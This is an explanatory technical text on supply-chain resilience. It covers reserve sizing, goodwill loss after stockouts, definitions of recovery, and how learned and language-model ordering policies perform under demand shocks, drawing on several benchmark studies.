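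Ivanov summarises the usual test as a simple comparison: a supply chain is resilient if its time to survive is longer than its time to recover. He also notes that this gives no quantity. The gap between the two times supplies one if unmet demand disappears and the company knows what each missing unit costs:

loss = cost per missing unit × max(demand × time to recover − stock, 0).

Suppose a supplier needs six weeks to recover. The company sells 1,000 units a week and holds 4,000, enough for four weeks. It loses two weeks of sales, or 2,000 units, which at $50 a unit comes to $100,000.

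If demand also rises by half, the same stock lasts 4,000 ÷ 1,500 = 2.7 weeks. The company needs 9,000 units over the six weeks and has 4,000, so it is short of 5,000 and loses $250,000. The 50% rise in demand increases the loss by 150% because the stock covers most of the original demand but none of the increase. An error in the estimated recovery time has a similar effect. If the supplier takes eight weeks to recover instead of six, the loss at normal demand doubles to $200,000.

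The company would therefore need 2,000 extra units to get through the closure alone and 5,000 to get through the closure and the surge together. Buying the first 2,000 and buying the other 3,000 are separate decisions. Suppose holding a unit costs $2 a year, a closure has a 5% chance in any year, and half of all closures coincide with a surge.

| Part of the reserve | Yearly cost | Chance of needing it in a year | Average yearly saving |
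|---|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 units | $4,000 | 5% | $5,000 |
| Next 3,000 units | $6,000 | 2.5% | $3,750 |

Only the first part pays for itself. However, $50 a unit may be far too low for something like a ventilator part, where the main harm from a shortage is to patients. At $100, the second part saves $7,500 a year and is worth buying.

The controller affects this calculation because it determines how much stock is on hand when the supplier stops. Alibaba's learned policy reduced domestic stock by about two days' worth of sales, which saves money in ordinary times but shortens the time to survive by about the same amount. Programmers also have to exclude any reserve from the stock figure the controller receives. Otherwise an order-up-to policy would count the extra 2,000 units towards its target and order 2,000 fewer, which would cancel the reserve.

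If the four weeks of cover include goods already on the way, the gap ends when the first new delivery arrives, not when the supplier restarts. With a lead time of one week, the gap is then three weeks and the loss is $150,000.

### Failures that outlast the shock

The loss formula assumes that customers come back as soon as the shelves are full. Barati and Hu drop this assumption in some of their scenarios by adding customer goodwill, a number that multiplies average demand. After each period,

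new goodwill = 0.90 × old goodwill if any demand went unmet, and 1.01 × old goodwill otherwise.

Goodwill cannot fall below 0.2 or rise above 2. To undo one stockout, the controller needs *n* good periods such that 0.90 × 1.01ⁿ = 1. This gives

*n* = ln(1 ÷ 0.90) ÷ ln 1.01 = 10.6.

Goodwill therefore holds steady when there are 10.6 periods without a stockout for every period with one, or when 91.37% of periods have no stockout. Below that share, demand drifts down towards the floor. In Barati and Hu's 30-period simulations, demand ends about 7% higher than it began if there are two stockouts, but about 5% lower if there are three.

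A shock that causes stockouts in five periods in a row reduces demand to 59% of its earlier level. Demand recovers to only 76% of that level after 25 periods without a stockout, and recovers fully after 53.

In the reserve example, the two lost weeks reduce demand by 19%. If goodwill then grows by 1% a week, demand takes 21 weeks to return to 1,000 units, and the company meanwhile misses about 2,200 more sales. Those missed sales cost about $110,000, slightly more than the shortage itself. A company that sizes its reserve only for the weeks of empty shelves would buy too little.

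The fill rate is a poor guide to this kind of damage because the rule treats a shortage of one unit and an empty shelf alike. Suppose one shop meets 95% of demand in every period, while another meets all of it in 19 periods out of 20 and none in the twentieth. Both have a fill rate of 95%, but the first shop's demand falls to the floor of 20% within 16 periods, and the second shop's demand grows by about 9% every 20 periods. Barati and Hu note that controllers with high fill rates can fall short of the 91.37% threshold.

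Real customers are unlikely to behave so mechanically, and most would forgive one missing item more readily than an empty shop. The threshold also depends on the two chosen factors, and would be about 84% if a stockout reduced demand by 5% instead of 10%. For hospital gloves, the rule may even be backwards, since a ward that has run out has a reason to order more next time. The rule best suits shops with competitors nearby.

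Other delayed effects come from the orders themselves. Ivanov and Dolgui (2021), in *Stress testing supply chains and creating viable ecosystems*, warn of unstable production and stock levels after a disruption, which can cause both new shortages and expensive surpluses. A simulation that stops when the fill rate returns to normal will miss these effects, including a surplus like the one the 28-day average produced in the earlier shop example.

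### What counts as recovery

Once goodwill has fallen to its floor, the shop has lost four-fifths of its demand, and a controller can easily fill every order that remains. The fill rate returns to 100%. Whether the shop has recovered depends on whether recovery is defined by fill rate or by demand.

The strictest common definition of recovery is a return to the previous level of service. A second definition accepts any stable new level. A third requires that the system kept providing essentials. Ivanov and Dolgui call this viability, the ability of a supply chain to survive in a changing environment over the long term, if necessary by changing its structure. They contrast it with resilience in the sense of bouncing back, and argue that a return to previous conditions may no longer be possible in a long crisis.

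Three imaginary stores show how much the choice matters. Each had a fill rate of 100% and steady demand before the shock.

| | Store A | Store B | Store C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill rate after the shock | 0% for three weeks, then 100% | 70% for two weeks, then 90% | 60%, then 4 points higher each week up to 100% |
| Weeks until the old level returns | 3 | Never | 10 |
| Weeks until service settles | 3 | 2 | 10 |
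| Lowest fill rate | 0% | 70% | 60% |
| Demand lost in the first 10 weeks | 3.0 weeks' worth | 1.4 weeks' worth | 2.2 weeks' worth |
| Demand lost in a year | 3.0 weeks' worth | 5.6 weeks' worth | 2.2 weeks' worth |

Store A is the first to regain its old level, Store B is the first to settle, and Store C loses the least over a year. If customers need at least half of their normal supply, only Stores B and C remain viable. The ranking by loss also depends on the length of the test, since Store B loses the least over ten weeks but the most over a year.

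The old level is a reasonable standard for a short factory closure because the factory will reopen. In a memory-chip shortage that lasts for years, every phone maker's controller would fail that standard, so it would not help anyone choose between them. Some software uses the first definition without making this obvious. Strzoda and colleagues put the time after recovery in the same category as the time before the shock, because service in their simulated networks always returned to its old level. Their programs therefore have no separate label for what happens at Store B.

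Accepting any stable level as recovery has the opposite weakness, because a store that settles at 30% would also count as recovered. Koenig and colleagues' tool partly corrects for this by dividing the new level by the old one, which gives 90% for Store B. For crises that require a new way of working, Ivanov describes another measure, the time to adapt, which runs from recognising the disruption to starting the adaptation. It suits a factory that switches to making ventilators, because returning to its old output would not help.

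Viability fits a pandemic best, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. Ivanov and Dolgui apply it mainly to whole networks of supply chains that provide food, health care or transport. A grocer can go bankrupt while the network remains viable, if other shops feed its customers. Their essay sets no numerical minimum. Anyone testing the controller of a hospital glove store for viability therefore has to ask the wards, before seeing the results, how many boxes they need to keep treating patients safely.

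## Learned ordering policies under demand shocks

A learned policy decides how much to order based on patterns in its training data, where large shocks are rare. It may therefore perform well for months and then fail badly when demand jumps. Researchers have looked for such failures in simulation, most broadly in *gym-invmgmt*, the set of simulated supply chains that the previous section's goodwill rule came from.

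### Amazon's early learned policies

*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) provided some of the first evidence that learned policies can order for thousands of products. The researchers, at Amazon, trained a neural network on two years of weekly data for 80,000 products and tested it on 19 later weeks. To estimate the demand that went unrecorded when a product was out of stock, they counted how many customers viewed its web page during that time. If 5% of visitors normally buy and 200 people view the page while the product is out of stock, the demand estimate rises by 10.

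The benchmark for each policy was the profit of an Oracle, a reference controller given future demand, prices and lead times in advance. Starting from ordinary stock levels, the learned policy earned 79% of the Oracle's profit and a standard order-up-to rule earned 65%. Starting with no stock, roughly a shop's position after a long shortage, the learned policy earned 58% and the order-up-to rule 29%. In a live trial with 10,000 products over 26 weeks, the learned policy held about 12% less stock than the company's existing system, with no detectable loss of revenue.

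Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, modelled suppliers who send only part of an order or split it into several shipments. They trained another network to imitate such deliveries and added it to the simulation. In a replay of the year to February 2020, a policy trained with these deliveries earned 18% more than a standard rule, while one trained on complete deliveries earned 10% more. The replay used the same delivery model that the first policy was trained on, which favoured that policy. In two live trials, profit rose by 3.5% and 2.7%, this time with more stock than under the existing system. Madeka and colleagues' data end in August 2019, so neither paper's replay includes the pandemic.

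### How gym-invmgmt works

Barati and Hu built their simulator to compare very different controllers under the same conditions. In the main network, raw-material suppliers serve three factories, which ship through two distributors to one shop. A simpler network is a single line of companies. Unlike in the Beer Game, one controller places the orders for the whole network. A run lasts 30 periods, and each period has five steps:

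1. The controller requests a quantity on every link, and the simulator works out how much each supplier can send.
2. Earlier orders arrive and new ones enter the supply line.
3. The simulator updates goodwill according to the previous period's service.
4. Customers place their orders, and the shop fills what it can.
5. The simulator adds up revenue and subtracts the costs of buying, producing, holding stock and running short.

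The first step separates requested orders from filled ones:

filled order = min(requested order, what the supplier can send).

Suppose the shop requests 100 units and the distributor has 60. Only 60 units enter the supply line, and the controller observes that number in the next period. If it observed 100, an order-up-to policy would count 40 units that will never arrive and order 40 too few. A real buyer may not learn that 40 units are missing until the delivery arrives, so the simulator omits one difficulty of a real shortage.

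Barati and Hu combine two networks, four demand patterns, goodwill switched on or off, and two treatments of unmet demand (backlog or lost sales), which would give 32 scenarios. The demand patterns are steady demand, a replay of 30 volatile days of Walmart sales, a trend with seasons, and a trend with seasons and a sudden shock. Barati and Hu exclude eight scenarios that pair goodwill with steady demand or the Walmart sales. They also exclude two that would treat the Walmart sales as full demand in a lost-sales setting, because sales records omit unmet demand. They run each controller on the remaining 22 scenarios with ten random seeds each, for 220 runs per controller.

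Many of the controllers come in two versions. A "blind" version infers demand from past sales and the state of the network, while an "informed" version also receives facts about how the simulator generates demand. Without this separation, a controller could appear to order well only because its designers had given it a better forecast.

### Shares of the Oracle's profit

The table shows average profit as a share of the Oracle's. "Changing demand" includes the Walmart scenarios as well as the trends and shocks.

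| Controller | Version | Steady demand | Changing demand | Goodwill | All 22 | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming | Informed | 97% | 99% | 89% | 95% | 7.7 |
| Stochastic programming | Blind | 92% | 61% | 58% | 66% | 10.3 |
| Planning for the average | Informed | 80% | 50% | 58% | 58% | 1.0 |
| Best fast learned policy | Informed | 74% | 77% | 71% | 75% | 0.23 |
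| Standard rule with a learned correction | Informed | 87% | 68% | 73% | 73% | 0.22 |
| Order-up-to rule for the network | Informed | 88% | 67% | 71% | 72% | 0.05 |
| Imitation-learned policy | Blind | 95% | 33% | 59% | 53% | 0.27 |

The best fast learned policy uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which Barati and Hu trained by reinforcement learning. It earned less than the order-up-to rule when demand was steady and more when demand changed. The learned correction, which adjusts the orders of a standard rule, hardly seems worth the effort. A similar rule without any learning came within about a point of it, and in the blind versions the rule without learning was slightly ahead, at 58.4% against 58.0%.

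Barati and Hu also tried Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small language model. When they asked it for orders directly, it ordered too much, gave answers in the wrong format and took several minutes per run. It did better when it only chose the settings of a fixed rule, once per run. This approach earned 60% of the Oracle's profit, about the same as a simple blind rule that runs in a few hundredths of a second.

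### Copying an expert

An imitation-learned policy copies the orders of an expert, usually a program with more information or computing time. The policy in the table comes from DAgger, a method that has the learner run the supply chain, records what the expert would have ordered in each situation the learner reaches, and adds these examples to the training data. The learner can therefore learn to correct its own small mistakes, at least under the kind of demand it was trained on.

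The imitation learner earned 95% of the Oracle's profit when demand was steady, but 33% when demand changed. Barati and Hu attribute the fall to distribution shift, because a trend or a shock takes the supply network into states that the learner's training examples don't cover. A policy trained only on an expert's orders for nearly full shelves can't be relied on to order sensibly when the shelves are empty and demand has doubled.

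Imitation may not explain the whole fall. Blind stochastic programming does not use imitation, yet its share fell by 31 points, half as much as the imitation-learned policy's, so some of the loss probably comes from not knowing how demand will change. The imitation-learned policy also did well on the Walmart sales, even though they were unfamiliar and volatile, but Barati and Hu had scaled them to the usual average. A lasting change in the level of demand seems to have been harder to handle than volatility.

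The share for another policy, which first learned from the Oracle and then trained only on steady demand, fell from 84% to 3%. One drawback of learning from the Oracle is that it orders with exact knowledge of future demand and so needs no safety stock. Madeka and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work at another retailer, arguing that a network that copies decisions made with hindsight cannot learn how uncertainty should affect an order.

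### Planning for one future or several

Planning for the average means finding the orders that would be best if demand followed its expected path exactly, which can overestimate profit. Suppose a shop makes $5 on each unit it sells and loses $1 on each unit left over, and demand is equally likely to be 10 or 30. The average demand is 20, so the program orders 20 and calculates a profit of $100. If demand is 10, the actual profit is only 10 × 5 − 10 × 1 = $40. If demand is 30, the shop sells all 20 units and makes $100. Averaging the two cases gives a true expected profit of $70.

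Stochastic programming accounts for both low and high demand. An order of 30 makes $30 if demand is low and $150 if it is high, for an average of $90. The program in gym-invmgmt extends this to many periods by building a tree of possible futures. It looks for the orders with the highest average profit across all of them, places the first order, and repeats the process in the next period with the new stock levels.

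Demand information raised the share for stochastic programming by 29 points but the share for planning for average demand by only nine, because a correct average still leaves out the risk that demand will be far from it. In the single-line network, the planner that used the average could run seriously short of stock even with the information.

Informed stochastic programming also receives unusually good information. It is given the average path of future demand, including the timing and size of any shock, so it has to cope only with random variation around that path. A grocer with the same information would have known in January 2020 how far sales would rise in March and when they would fall again. The 99% result under changing demand therefore shows how well the program plans with an accurate forecast. For a shock nobody predicted, the blind version's 61% is a better guide to performance.

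When goodwill is switched on, information raises the share from 57.9% to 89.1%. This is plausibly because some customers stay away after a shortage, and the blind planner responds to the lower sales by ordering less, which causes another shortage in the next busy period. The bakery that kept baking fewer loaves had a similar problem, except that its customers had not left. The percentages in these scenarios may overstate every controller's performance, because future demand depends on each controller's own service and Barati and Hu could not prove that their Oracle finds the best possible plan.

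### Training on varied demand

The best learned policy, which was trained on both changing and steady demand, did about as well under each. Its training used domain randomisation, in which the simulator chose a new combination of demand pattern, random variation, goodwill and treatment of unmet demand at the start of every run. The policy therefore could not rely on a strategy that suited only one kind of demand.

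Varied training was not enough by itself, since three other reinforcement-learned policies with the same kind of training lost between 10 and 21 points when demand changed. Varied training also seems to reduce earnings when demand is steady, an effect Barati and Hu call a "generalization tax". The best learned policy earned 74% in steady demand, while the order-up-to rule earned 88%. A shop that rarely faces demand shocks could therefore lose more in normal years than it gains during a shock.

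Because the test scenarios resemble those in training, the test shows that a policy can handle changes it has practised, but not that it can handle a surprise. Developers have to decide how far demand may vary in training. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the same technique to laser control, calls this choice "inherently brittle", since too narrow a range gives the controller too little variety to learn from. The paper uses a method that widens the range automatically while the controller succeeds in more than half of its attempts. The same problem should arise with stock. A policy trained on demand up to twice the normal level has no experience of a hospital that suddenly needs ten times as many masks as usual.

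### A buying loop after an earthquake

*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) tested learned ordering policies under conditions missing from their training data. The policies learned from weekly sales at Corporación Favorita, a grocer in Ecuador, over 42 weeks of 2013, which did not include Christmas. They then managed 30,000 products in a simulation from 2014 to 2017, a period with several Christmases and a surge in demand after the April 2016 earthquake. Simulated deliveries took about five weeks.

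Typical policies reacted sensibly when a surge emptied the shelves, placing large orders and then returning to normal. One policy, trained on a sample of 1,000 products, bought more and more after the earthquake, and its stock kept growing. The researchers found the cause by looking at its orders for a single product. Within the usual range of up to about 300 units in stock, the policy ordered less as stock rose. Above that range it had no training examples, and its orders were essentially noise. The large orders after the surge pushed stock above 300 units, where the policy kept buying although it already had far too much.

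An order-up-to policy cannot fall into this loop because it subtracts the existing stock from a fixed target. A learned policy has no such subtraction built in. However, inventory theory provides rules that the best policy must obey in this setting, even when nobody can calculate the policy itself:

- An extra unit in stock or on the way should never increase the new order.
- It should not reduce the new order by more than one unit.
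- A unit ordered recently should reduce the new order at least as much as a unit ordered earlier, because it is more likely to be still unsold when the new order arrives.

Maggiar and colleagues added these rules to the training as penalties:

training score = profit − *λ* × sum of max(0, violation)².

If the policy orders 0.2 units more for each extra unit in stock, the violation of the first rule is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. The weight *λ* was one million in this experiment, so even small violations led to large penalties. A policy trained with the penalties on the same 1,000 products did not enter a buying loop during the earthquake.

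The researchers repeated the training 200 times with different samples of 1,000 products. The median test score was almost the same without penalties (2,198) as with them (2,200), but the mean without penalties was about −735,000. A single policy scoring −147 million would produce that mean if the other 199 performed normally. A company that trained one policy and looked at typical results would probably not notice the danger. The mean scores printed for the penalised policies are identical to the medians printed for the unpenalised ones, which looks like a copying error, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. However, the paper's charts show far fewer very bad results with the penalties.

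More training data also helped. With samples of 10,000 products, the mean without penalties was 2,232 and the median 2,240, so the disastrous results had almost disappeared. In a separate experiment with immediate deliveries, Maggiar and colleagues trained an unpenalised policy on about 33,000 products and 84 weeks of data. Over a period that included the earthquake, the policy earned 0.85% more than a forecast combined with an order-up-to rule.

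The penalties don't guarantee sensible orders, because training applies them only at the stock levels it happens to reach. A simple limit on stock or order size, enforced outside the neural network, would be a sensible addition. Building the subtraction into the policy, as Alibaba's DeepStock does, also encourages sensible orders and makes training easier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that one common training method needed 32 attempts with different settings to beat a rival method, but only seven when the policy had this structure.

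### Following recent demand

A policy can also fail because it reacts to recent demand in the wrong way. In *Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand*, Haines and Baisa (2026) simulated a product with average demand of either 5 or 25 units a day. The average had a 3% chance of switching each day, and the controllers could not observe the switch directly. They compared a learned policy with a memory, a learned policy that saw only the last five days of demand, and a fixed rule with a reorder point and a target.

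The two learned policies performed equally well when delivery was immediate. With a lead time of ten days, the policy with a memory scored 329, the other learned policy 151 and the fixed rule −201. Haines and Baisa conclude that memory helps a policy recognise the current level of demand, and that this matters more when orders take longer to arrive.

I doubt that this explains the gap. Checking whether a single day's demand reaches 13 is enough to tell an average of 5 from an average of 25 with more than 99% accuracy. The policy without a memory received five days of demand, along with its stock and every order on the way. Training may account for much of the difference. Several policies were still improving when training stopped, the policy without a memory was furthest from finished at the ten-day lead time, and Haines and Baisa trained each policy only once. In a real epidemic, where demand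 may rise by a few per cent a week, a memory could be more useful than it was here.

The fixed rule was also a weak baseline. Its target for the ten-day lead time was 75 units, including everything on order. Since each unit spends at least ten days in that total, the rule could supply no more than 7.5 units a day, half of average demand. A rule that changed its target when demand changed would be a fairer comparison, and Haines and Baisa suggest testing one.

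The winning policy earned its profits partly by allowing shortages. With a lead time of six days, it met 84% of demand, the lowest share of the three, and held half as much stock as the fixed rule. Its training rewarded this because storage was expensive and a missed sale cost only a few pounds. A hospital would have to set a much higher penalty for a missing item before training such a policy.

*Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control* (2026) examines when following recent demand stops being useful. Its method uses recent demand to predict future demand and guards against unfavourable variation around that prediction. In ordinary conditions, its average cost was 873, compared with 896 for a fixed order-up-to target. When the researchers made each period's demand independent of the last, the method's cost was 870, compared with 859 for the fixed target. Panic buying also makes recent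 demand a poor guide, because demand reverses suddenly.

### How fair the comparison is

Access to forecasts affects the ranking in gym-invmgmt more than anything else. Informed stochastic programming beats the best learned policy by 20 points, but although both have information about demand, stochastic programming has more. Among blind controllers, stochastic programming earned 66%, while a simple reorder-point rule earned 61% using about one three-hundredth of the computing time. Stochastic programming is a good choice for a company with reliable forecasts, but it is much harder to justify for a company without them.

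Learned policies run faster than informed stochastic programming, which needs about a quarter of a second per decision. On one machine, a million decisions would take roughly 71 hours with stochastic programming and about two with the learned policy. This difference could determine which method a retailer of Alibaba's size chooses, although such a company can spread the work over many computers. A hospital with a few hundred critical items could easily wait for the slower program. These timings also exclude training, which is worthwhile only if an organisation uses the policy many times.

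Luck in training may also have affected the results. Barati and Hu trained many of the learned policies only once for each network, and the ten random seeds vary only the test, not the training. In one case, the informed version of a policy earned 40% of the Oracle's profit, while the blind version earned 60%. The extra information itself could hardly have been harmful, and Barati and Hu trace the problem to poor training on the single-line network. The best learned policy's two-point lead over the rule with a learned correction could easily disappear if they trained both again.

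Even the hardest scenarios are milder than a pandemic. The network handles one product, so masks and ventilators never compete for the same budget, lorry or storeroom. Lead times are fixed and no factory closes. If each period is a day, a run of 30 periods is also too short for a second wave. Barati and Hu list random lead times, disruptions, several products and runs of 100 to 365 periods as future work. Without these additions, the benchmark cannot show how a learned policy would handle rising demand while deliveries slowed, the combination that left the glove store with unfilled orders from the wards.

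*Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its demand shocks change the number of customers and the mix of customer types, and its supply shocks make suppliers fill fewer orders and deliver stock late. The researchers test every policy on the same customers and shocks, and measure performance during the disruption, during the recovery, and over the whole run.

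## Unstable ordering in supply chains run by language models

A language model may place different orders when given the same figures because its replies are partly random, whereas a trained ordering network usually returns the same order. In a chatbot, this randomness slightly changes a sentence. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how such a difference can lead to a different course of events when an agent acts on its replies. In a supply chain, ordering ten extra cases this week changes next week's stock, which changes the next order. To measure the size of this effect, Long and colleagues had language models play the Beer Game 30 times under identical conditions.

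### Four agents against a hundred students

A separate copy of the model runs each of the four companies and must reply every week with an order in a fixed format. Customer demand steps up from four cases a week to eight, as is usual in the game. Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 failed at the format, breaking the basic ordering rules more than a quarter of the time.

Long and colleagues compared the AI results with games played by more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Eleven student teams spent an average of $3,207 over 20 weeks. The best AI configuration spent $652, about 80% less. It used Qwen2.5 3B, a very small model, with a spending limit and a weekly message telling every company what customers had bought.

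The student average is easy to beat because a few bad teams raise it. The median team spent $1,735 and the best team $695.50, so the best configuration was 62% cheaper than the median team but only 6% cheaper than the best team. GPT-5 mini, without any aids, spent $2,142, a third less than the student average, but seven of the eleven teams spent less. On the other hand, Long and colleagues left out a twelfth team that spent $208,920, which would have made the student average much higher.

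The table shows 30 runs of a longer, 25-week game. Variation is the standard deviation of total cost divided by its mean.

| Model, without aids | Mean cost | Variation | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |

The runs differed only in the models' choices. A company that tested GPT-5 mini once could easily have gotten a result half or twice as good as the next run's.

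A model with higher average costs can seem steadier when variation is given as a percentage. In the 20-week game, costs varied by 13% for the older GPT-4o mini and 42% for GPT-5 mini, but the standard deviations were almost the same, at $891 and $906. GPT-4o mini's percentage was lower because its average cost, $7,093, was more than three times as high.

The students were less consistent than any of these models. Their costs varied by about 90% of the mean, even without the excluded team. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast after running each set-up 32 times with random demand. In one comparison, the variance of orders averaged 39 for a DeepSeek model and 8,434 for human players, but the medians were 19 and 20, so a few people's very large orders account for most of the gap. The student teams were also made up of different people,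 each playing once, whereas a firm that installs one ordering system has more reason to expect the same behaviour every time.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip ratio compares the variance of orders over the weeks of a single game. Long and colleagues take one week and compare the orders across many runs of the game. They use "agent bullwhip" for the growth of these differences, which they measure in two directions. If *q*(*k*, *t*) is the order that company *k* places in week *t*, counting up from the retailer, then

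growth up the chain = variance across runs of *q*(*k*, *t*) ÷ variance across runs of *q*(*k* − 1, *t*)

growth over time = variance across runs of *q*(*k*, *t* + 1) ÷ variance across runs of *q*(*k*, *t*).

Suppose that in week 15 of three runs the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The variance across runs is 1 for the retailer and 16 for the wholesaler, so it grows sixteenfold in one step up the chain. If the wholesaler then orders 2, 8 and 14 in week 16, its variance is 36, and the growth over time is 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25.

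A supply chain can have one kind of bullwhip without the other. If a factory brewed nothing one week and 40 cases the next, identically in every run, it would have a severe ordinary bullwhip but no agent bullwhip, and its managers could at least plan for the swings.

With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed most. Each company's orders also varied more between runs as the game went on, even though the agents received feedback on their costs. Amar also found marked differences between reruns of a similar game.

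Long games are a harder test than short ones. GPT-5 mini's average cost rose from $2,142 over 20 weeks to $3,927 over 25. If the two versions were otherwise alike, costs averaged about $357 a week over the last five weeks, compared with $107 a week over the first 20.

### Variance from demand and variance from decisions

In real use, demand differs from one month to the next, so some of the variation in orders is a reasonable response to customers. Long and colleagues separate the two sources with a standard identity:

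total variance = variance of the average order between demand patterns + average variance between runs with the same demand pattern.

The variance in a factory's orders has two parts, called demand bullwhip and decision bullwhip. The first comes from differences in customer demand, and the second from differences in orders when demand is the same. For example, suppose there are two equally likely demand patterns, one calm and one with a surge, and two runs of each. The factory orders 4 and 8 cases in the calm runs, and 10 and 26 in the surge runs. The average orders are 6 and 18, and the variance of these averages, 36, is the demand bullwhip. The variances within each pair are 4 and 64, and their average, 34, is the decision bullwhip. The total variance is 70, so almost half of it comes from orders that differ between runs with the same demand.

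When every run has the same demand, there is only one average order, so the first part is zero. This is true of any fixed demand pattern, including the step from four cases to eight. But with the step, an agent may still order erratically because the shock has upset the chain. Long and colleagues therefore ran the game again with customers buying four cases every week. Orders still spread apart, a little at the retailer and much more upstream and in later weeks. Since customer demand never changed, the agents had produced the instability themselves.

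People behave much the same way. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues told ten student teams that demand would stay at four cases a week and quizzed them to check that they understood. Ordering four cases every week would have minimised the cost. Across the eight teams analysed, the factory's largest order averaged 215 cases. The median player took account of only 8% of the supply line. Some players knew that ordering four was best but expected their teammates to make mistakes, so they ordered extra stock as protection, which caused the trouble they feared. When each player had three automated partners that followed the best rule, players' orders varied less than half as much as those of the retailers in the first experiment, who also faced constant orders.

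A small random error can grow considerably even when every company follows a sensible rule. In a simplified model, Long and colleagues let each company use an order-up-to policy with a smoothed forecast, but add a random error to its target each week. The variance that a company inherits from the one below it then grows by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*² ÷ (2 − *λ*),

where *θ* is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers and *λ* is the weight of the latest order in the forecast. Each company also adds an error of its own, which counts twice because a target that is one case too high this week usually leads to a correction next week.

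With *θ* = 4 and *λ* = 0.2, Γ is about 3.3. If the error in each target has a standard deviation of one case, the standard deviation of orders is 1.4 cases for the retailer and at least 10 for the factory. Long and colleagues don't suggest that language models follow this formula, but it shows how little randomness can make a chain of four companies hard to manage.

### Majority votes

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most frequent reply. Long and colleagues did this for every order, first with 10 replies and then with 100. With 100 replies per order, a 25-week game requires 10,000 replies, compared with 100 when the model is asked once per order. Neither version made the orders noticeably steadier, and extreme orders remained.

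The simplified model only partly explains this. In that model, the variance at the factory is proportional to the variance of the individual errors, so if voting removed nine-tenths of the error variance, it would also remove nine-tenths of the factory variance. Either voting did not steady the individual orders much, or the chain magnified the remaining differences far more than it would in the model.

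Suppose a model that faces a backlog orders 10 cases in 51% of runs and 40 in the other 49%. Even with 100 runs, a majority vote would choose 40 about four times in ten. Voting helps when the model usually gives the same answer and sometimes slips, but not when its answers are split almost evenly. Long and colleagues take this second case to be the main problem, and point to systematic errors such as overreacting to backlogs and ignoring beer already on its way.

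Some bad ordering rules are unstable even without randomness. Croson and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which players who neglect the supply line and order aggressively can make the chain chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until the outcomes have little in common. In a chaotic chain, voting would have to remove almost all the randomness to help.

### Spending limits and shared information

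Long and colleagues found that a simpler remedy worked better. They gave each agent a fixed budget and rejected any order that exceeded the remaining funds. If an agent orders far too much after a stockout, the limit blocks the order before its effect spreads up the chain.

| Model, 20-week game | Mean cost without limit | Mean cost with limit | Change | Standard deviation without and with limit |
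|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,608 | −25% | $906, $631 |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,351 | −39% | $891, $243 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $2,080 | $1,235 | −41% | $956, $454 |

The limit matters less for a model that seldom places panic orders. It reduced costs by 3% for Qwen2.5 3B, which cost only $728 without it. In the 25-week game, the limit cut Qwen-3 4B's costs by 22%, its variation from 26% to 12%, and the cost of its worst run by 45%.

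Telling every company what customers had bought that week also reduced costs, by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. A five-week history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's figure alone.

The evidence on sharing stock levels conflicts. Long and colleagues found that sharing them helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that sharing stocks and backlogs reduced the variance of orders in all four of their agent groups. Jiang and colleagues used different models and a steady random demand, and either difference could explain the disagreement, so a firm would have to test its own system.

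Changing the instructions has similarly unpredictable effects. Asking for the lowest "weighted average of backlog and holding costs" instead of the lowest total cost reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. In Long and colleagues' results, the same change raised Qwen2.5 3B's costs by 70% and GPT-5 mini's by 22%, although they describe the effect on advanced models as negligible.

### Training one model for all four companies

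The most effective remedy was to train the model on the game itself. Long and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each decision against alternatives that the same model has tried:

1. The model plays a group of complete games, running all four companies in each.
2. For each order, a program adds up the company's costs from that week to the end of the game.
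3. The program compares this sum with the sums for the same company and week in the other games.
4. It adjusts the model to make the better orders more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

If the wholesaler's orders in week 6 of four games lead to later costs of $200, $240, $260 and $300, the average is $250. Training makes the two orders with below-average costs more likely and the other two less likely. The method doesn't need a separate estimate of how good each situation is, which would be hard to learn when deliveries take weeks and each company sees only its own part of the chain.

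After training, Qwen-3 4B's mean cost in the 25-week game fell from $1,585 to $952, the variation in cost fell from 26% to 13%, and the cost of its worst run fell from $2,847 to $1,353. No company ordered 100 cases or more in any week, even without a spending limit. Adding the limit to the trained model improved results only slightly.

The limit alone reduced the variation as much as training did. It accounted for about 86% of the improvement in the worst run, but only 55% of the improvement in the mean. The limit takes only a few lines of code, so it is a good option for a firm that rents a closed model and cannot retrain it.

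Long and colleagues gave each company its own model and trained it only on that company's orders and costs. Extreme orders persisted, and the chain's total costs were higher than with the untrained model. They conclude that good training depends on cost information from the whole chain.

Their results do not quite support this. The successful training also based each company's reward on its own costs, because that worked better than using the chain's total. The remaining difference is that a single model learned from all four companies' orders. Firms that refuse to share their accounts might still be able to train a common model in a simulator, since the training demand was artificial.

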